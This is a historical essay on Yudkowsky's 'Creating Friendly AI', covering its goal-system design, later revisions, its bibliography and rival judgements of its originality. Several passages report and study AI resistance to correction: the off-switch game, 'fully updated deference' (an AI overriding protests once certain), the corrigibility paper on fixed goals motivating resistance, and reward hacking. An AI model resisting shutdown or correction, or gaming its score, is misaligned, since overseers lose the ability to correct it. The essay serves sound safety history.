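The design was still changing shortly before the launch. In the draft he circulated in April 2001, Yudkowsky called this part "causal rewrite semantics" and put the material on Bayesian learning and affirmations under external reference semantics. By June he had moved that material to a new part on clean goal systems at the front of the design chapter.

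Yudkowsky conceded that some circularity might be unavoidable. The AI judges each part of its goal system by means of the whole, so the whole has to meet its own standards. He argued that a system designed to examine itself has no reason to be lenient with itself. But an AI with a mistaken standard can examine itself thoroughly and still approve the mistake. An AI that considered painting cars green a good reason for having been built would pass its own examination. The scheme therefore needs a sound core to begin with, which he called a seed of Friendliness. Creating Friendly AI explains what this core should do in much more detail than how to program it.

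Neither kind of semantics has a clear source. Philosophers had long said that people should revise their principles and their particular judgements in light of each other, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium in 1971. Shapers and anchors work in much the same way. The idea of having a mind assess the causes of its own goals, down to the code, seems to be Yudkowsky's.

### Later judgements on the design

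*Creating Friendly AI* assumed that an AI should act on individuals' present wishes. Yudkowsky dropped this assumption first, proposing in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster. He also gave up much of the book's optimism. *What is Friendly AI?* estimates that creating a Friendly AI takes little effort compared with creating an AI at all, but by 2022, in the essay *AGI Ruin*, he expected the attempt to fail by default and kill everyone.

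Yudkowsky also abandoned his "Law of Pragmatism", which held that any form of thinking simple enough to formalise mathematically is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. By 2008 he regarded his early resistance to precision as a mistake. Imprecision weakened the book's semantics most, because without equations nobody could prove that they would work or find exactly where they would fail.

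Yudkowsky kept other parts of *Creating Friendly AI*. He defended ethical injunctions again, under the same name, in 2008. In the 2010s he still held that designers should never build a system that is looking for ways to harm them and then try to restrain it. This is the main point of unity of will.

External reference semantics is the proposal that most closely resembles later work. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the robot has a reason to let its owner switch it off, because the owner's decision is evidence about what the owner wants, and that this reason disappears as the robot becomes certain. The same happens in the illustration above.

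Yudkowsky came to think that making an AI uncertain about its goal was not enough, a difficulty he called "the problem of fully updated deference" in an essay on the website Arbital. Such an AI will learn from people for as long as they have something to teach it. Once it has learned all it can, it will act on its own conclusion despite their protests, even if its way of interpreting the evidence was faulty. He had intended causal validity semantics to let the AI doubt its way of interpreting evidence too, but had never made it precise enough to test against this objection.

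In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong started again, using mathematics. They asked how to build an AI that helps its programmers correct it, even though almost any fixed goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction, as in the green cars example. They showed that one promising method did not meet their requirements, and left the problem open.

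## Rival judgements of how original Friendly AI was

Soares, Yudkowsky and their co-authors returned to the problem of correcting an AI in 2015, but they started again instead of building on *Creating Friendly AI*. The book's historical importance therefore depends less on its solutions than on whether its questions and ideas were new. Its admirers, its critics and historians of the field disagree widely about that.

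### The book's own bibliography

The reference list in the edition that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reissued has 20 entries. Six are works of fiction. Five are about evolution and the mind, including Tooby and Cosmides's chapter on evolutionary psychology. Four are about nanotechnology and similar dangers: two books by Drexler, Freitas's calculation and Joy's article. The other five are Lenat's 1983 paper on EURISKO, Bostrom's paper on threats to human survival, Yudkowsky's own GISAI, Machiavelli's *The Prince*, and a 1946 Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere.

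I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge are not on the list. A reader who took it as a record of influences would wrongly conclude that Yudkowsky owed more to Machiavelli than to Vinge, who gave him the idea of the Singularity.

The list is a poor record, because it also leaves out 12 of the 17 works that Yudkowsky recommended in the book's appendix. Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the first novel he recommended, is missing, and so are Hall's and Voss's essays, the only two web texts he listed on Friendly AI itself. The list includes Matt Ridley's *The Red Queen*, but the appendix recommends a different book of his. Elsewhere in the text, Yudkowsky credits the word "Power" to Vinge and calls gradual uploading a "Moravec Transfer". He published the original as web pages, where an author can credit somebody with a link, and an editor evidently gave the list its present form years later.

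Good's absence is weak evidence that Yudkowsky did not know of him, because Vinge's 1993 essay, which quotes Good, is also missing, and Yudkowsky had certainly known that essay since 1998.

The list is better evidence of what he used. Lenat's paper is the only work on the list about how to build an AI, apart from an encyclopedia of cognitive science and his own GISAI. This fits a self-taught writer who learned much more from evolutionary psychology and novels than from AI journals. It also makes him less likely to have borrowed from 1990s academic work on safe software agents.

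### What people said in 2001

Two endorsements appear before the preface. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called the book "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years. Drexler praised the Singularity Institute for starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in how people imagine the future.

Drexler's comment is closer to a judgement of originality, since a blank spot is one nobody has filled. He had strongly recommended Hall's "Ethics for Machines" the year before, so he evidently thought it had left the spot mostly blank.

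Neither man was a detached reviewer. Goertzel was trying to build a general AI himself, and Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, where Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate. *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, illustrates how small this circle was. Its writer, who disagreed with Drexler about nanotechnology, met both Drexler and Hall at a Foresight weekend in 2005, among other "luminaries of transhumanism". The book's best-known endorser and one of the two authors it recommended on its own subject belonged to the same circle.

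The response was cooler outside that circle. *Wired* reported on the project in April 2001, and the AI researchers it quoted were indifferent. Their indifference is weak evidence about originality, because someone who thinks superhuman machines are too remote to worry about has no reason to ask who worried about them first.

Yudkowsky himself was sure he was offering something new. He wrote that the Singularity Institute considered the book's theory "superior to the existing body of discourse". He also wondered whether people thought of AIs as disguised humans only because nobody had published an alternative, in which case his book might "spread like wildfire", though he added that he would be very surprised if it did.

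In his preface, he gives other people more credit than that suggests. The book's FAQ section came from questions he had often heard on mailing lists over the years. He wrote the answers, but list members had raised many of the objections he was answering.

### His later credit to Good

Yudkowsky named Good more prominently in later work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. It describes the Singularity Institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and thus credits Good with the idea underlying the institute's work.

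They also write that later authors, including Vinge, called the same thing the Singularity. That blurs a distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2007, when he credited Good with the intelligence explosion and Vinge with the limit on prediction. By that division, the idea he took from page 47 of *True Names* differed from Good's. Neither idea concerns the goals of an AI, which are the subject of *Creating Friendly AI*.

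### Muehlhauser's timeline

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, published *AI Risk & Opportunity* in March 2012. He concluded that the ideas had developed over many decades "as they passed from mind to mind", rather than appearing all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men". When a reader doubted that such history was useful, he replied that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship". Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, was the most likely object of that worship, so Muehlhauser had no obvious motive to understate his originality.

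His timeline starts in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human except one man. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict the effects of an ultraintelligent machine, nine years before Vinge compared the future to a black hole.

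The dates support Muehlhauser's claim that the ideas developed gradually. Most of the general worries in *Creating Friendly AI* were in print by the time Yudkowsky was fourteen. But dates cannot show that one author influenced another. Of the dozen authors in the timeline, Yudkowsky had credited Vinge and Moravec by 2001. Good's ideas probably reached him through Vinge. There is no sign that he took anything from the rest.

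People can also reach such conclusions independently. In 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz, a critic of AI research and not a transhumanist, wrote that the first successes in AI might lead swiftly to artificial superintelligence.

Some entries in Muehlhauser's timeline make the early writers sound more theoretical than they were. He lists Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* under "convergent instrumental goals". Ryan wrote about one program that protects itself and acquires resources, whereas the convergent subgoals Yudkowsky described in 2001 follow from almost any long-term goal. A novel can illustrate that general claim, but Ryan would deserve credit for it only if he had stated it.

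A reader objected that Muehlhauser had left out the sceptics. The omission would be a serious fault in a survey of opinion, but it doesn't affect who stated an idea first.

The more important limit is that the timeline stops in 1993, three years before "Staring into the Singularity", so it cannot show what Yudkowsky added. None of its entries describes an AI that treats its own goals as uncertain or examines what caused them. Muehlhauser also said he had hoped to find a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but found none. By 2012, then, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had inherited or reinvented everything Muehlhauser thought worth keeping.

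### Eras and dates

In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) credit Yudkowsky with a new way of working on old worries about AI. They divide the history of the field into three eras and consider most thought before 2000 "extremely speculative". In the 2000s, on their account, people began to reason more rigorously about AI using decision theory and Bayesian probability, with Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the leading figures. The third era began soon after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

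The description fits his later work better than his work of 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* uses Bayes's theorem, but its central proposals contain no equations, and he distrusted formal theories of thinking at the time. Weld and Etzioni had already defined harmful side effects formally in 1994, but the claim is about most of the thought before 2000, so one exception does not refute it.

Burden and colleagues also describe the design inaccurately. They write that the AI's primary goal is to become more friendly and that it refines its idea of Friendliness by Bayesian reinforcement. In the book, Friendliness itself is the supergoal, and Bayesian reinforcement mainly teaches the AI which subgoals work. External reference semantics lets the AI revise the supergoal. It is also the part of the design with the best claim to be new, so their summary credits Yudkowsky for the wrong thing. They add that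 he regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete, but that does not make it unoriginal.

Some of the disagreements between histories are simple questions of date:

- Burden and colleagues trace the intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 paper, but Muehlhauser quotes Good describing it in 1959. The earlier date is right.
- *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) puts the "true origin" of the warning about extinction in Vinge's 1983 column. The sentences it quotes are about a world beyond our understanding and do not mention extinction. Good wrote in 1959 that the result might be "the extermination of the human race".
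- Burden and colleagues state that von Neumann first used the word "singularity" in this sense. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) treats this more cautiously, as a remark that von Neumann "is said to" have made in conversation and that Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. Either way, Yudkowsky got the word from Vinge.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives Yudkowsky the most credit. It traces the whole "AI Safety paradigm" to philosophers like him and Bostrom, and connects his scenarios with reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. But Lenat had reported a case of reward hacking in 1983, and Yudkowsky credited him for it. The paper also describes Yudkowsky as arguing that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and cause human extinction. He holds that view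 now, but he was far more optimistic in 2001.

### Who originated seed AI

In 2010, members of the web forum Yudkowsky had founded argued about a Wikipedia article that called him the originator of "Seed AI theory". One objected that he had only coined the term, and quoted Good's 1965 passage and Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus* (2000), in which people build a machine that knows how to build a machine smarter than itself. Another said he had not coined the term either. A third thought "Seed AI theory" probably meant Yudkowsky's own writings on the subject, which were certainly his, and suspected that the article was largely the institute's marketing.

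*Ventus* does not support the objection, because it came out two years after the first draft of CaTAI. A much better example is "The Machine", a 1935 story by John W. Campbell, the editor who later rejected Vinge's story about a superhuman. In it, people ask a thinking machine to make a better one, and it improves itself slowly at first, then faster and faster. There is no sign that Yudkowsky knew the story, but it describes runaway self-improvement 24 years before Good did.

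The dates show that the members were mostly disagreeing about what "seed AI" means. Someone who uses the term for any machine that improves itself must credit Campbell or Good, while someone who uses it for a program that starts below human level, perceives code directly and understands the purpose of every part of itself can credit Yudkowsky, who drew heavily on Lenat. Under either definition, the earliest known use of the term is Yudkowsky's, from September 1998.

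### Friendly AI as a product of transhumanism

Few people dispute that Friendly AI came out of transhumanism, and some critics go much further. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as a time of "close connections with transhumanism", and Yudkowsky used to sign his messages as a member of the Extropy Institute.

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their 2024 paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that the values behind much of the drive to build general AI have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies their argument to the AI safety movement and links its prominent thinkers to a "second wave"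 of eugenics.

Yudkowsky's early texts give some support to Gebru and Torres's claim about where his circle got its values. He ranked minds by intelligence and at first assumed that smarter ones would be more ethical. In "Algernon's Law" he wrote about surgery to raise intelligence, which he thought had to begin in infancy, before the patient could consent. His 2001 design fits the claim less well, because the Sysop would stop anyone from altering another person without permission. None of this shows that he had read any eugenicists. Gebru and Torres could be right about the source of the values even if every technical idea in *Creating Friendly AI* were new.

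The science journalist Adam Becker wrote along similar lines in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that Becker's book begins with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality. Becker told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that technology leaders' ideas go back to eugenic and Christian millenarian thought, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction".

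Becker's remark was about billionaires, but it is worth checking against Yudkowsky's work too. The hopes did come partly from science fiction, as Yudkowsky wrote in 1998. But in *Creating Friendly AI* he used films and novels largely to show what they got wrong about machines, and he took his argument about selfishness from Cosmides and Tooby.

Muehlhauser and these critics hardly disagree on the facts, and all of them think Yudkowsky inherited a great deal. They name different predecessors because Muehlhauser looked for people who had warned about machines, while Gebru, Torres and Becker looked for people who had wanted to perfect or transcend humanity.

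In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label "TESCREAL" "actually tell[s] us anything". It does little to explain Friendly AI, since More and den Otter belonged to the same movement as Yudkowsky and were among the sharpest critics of his plans.
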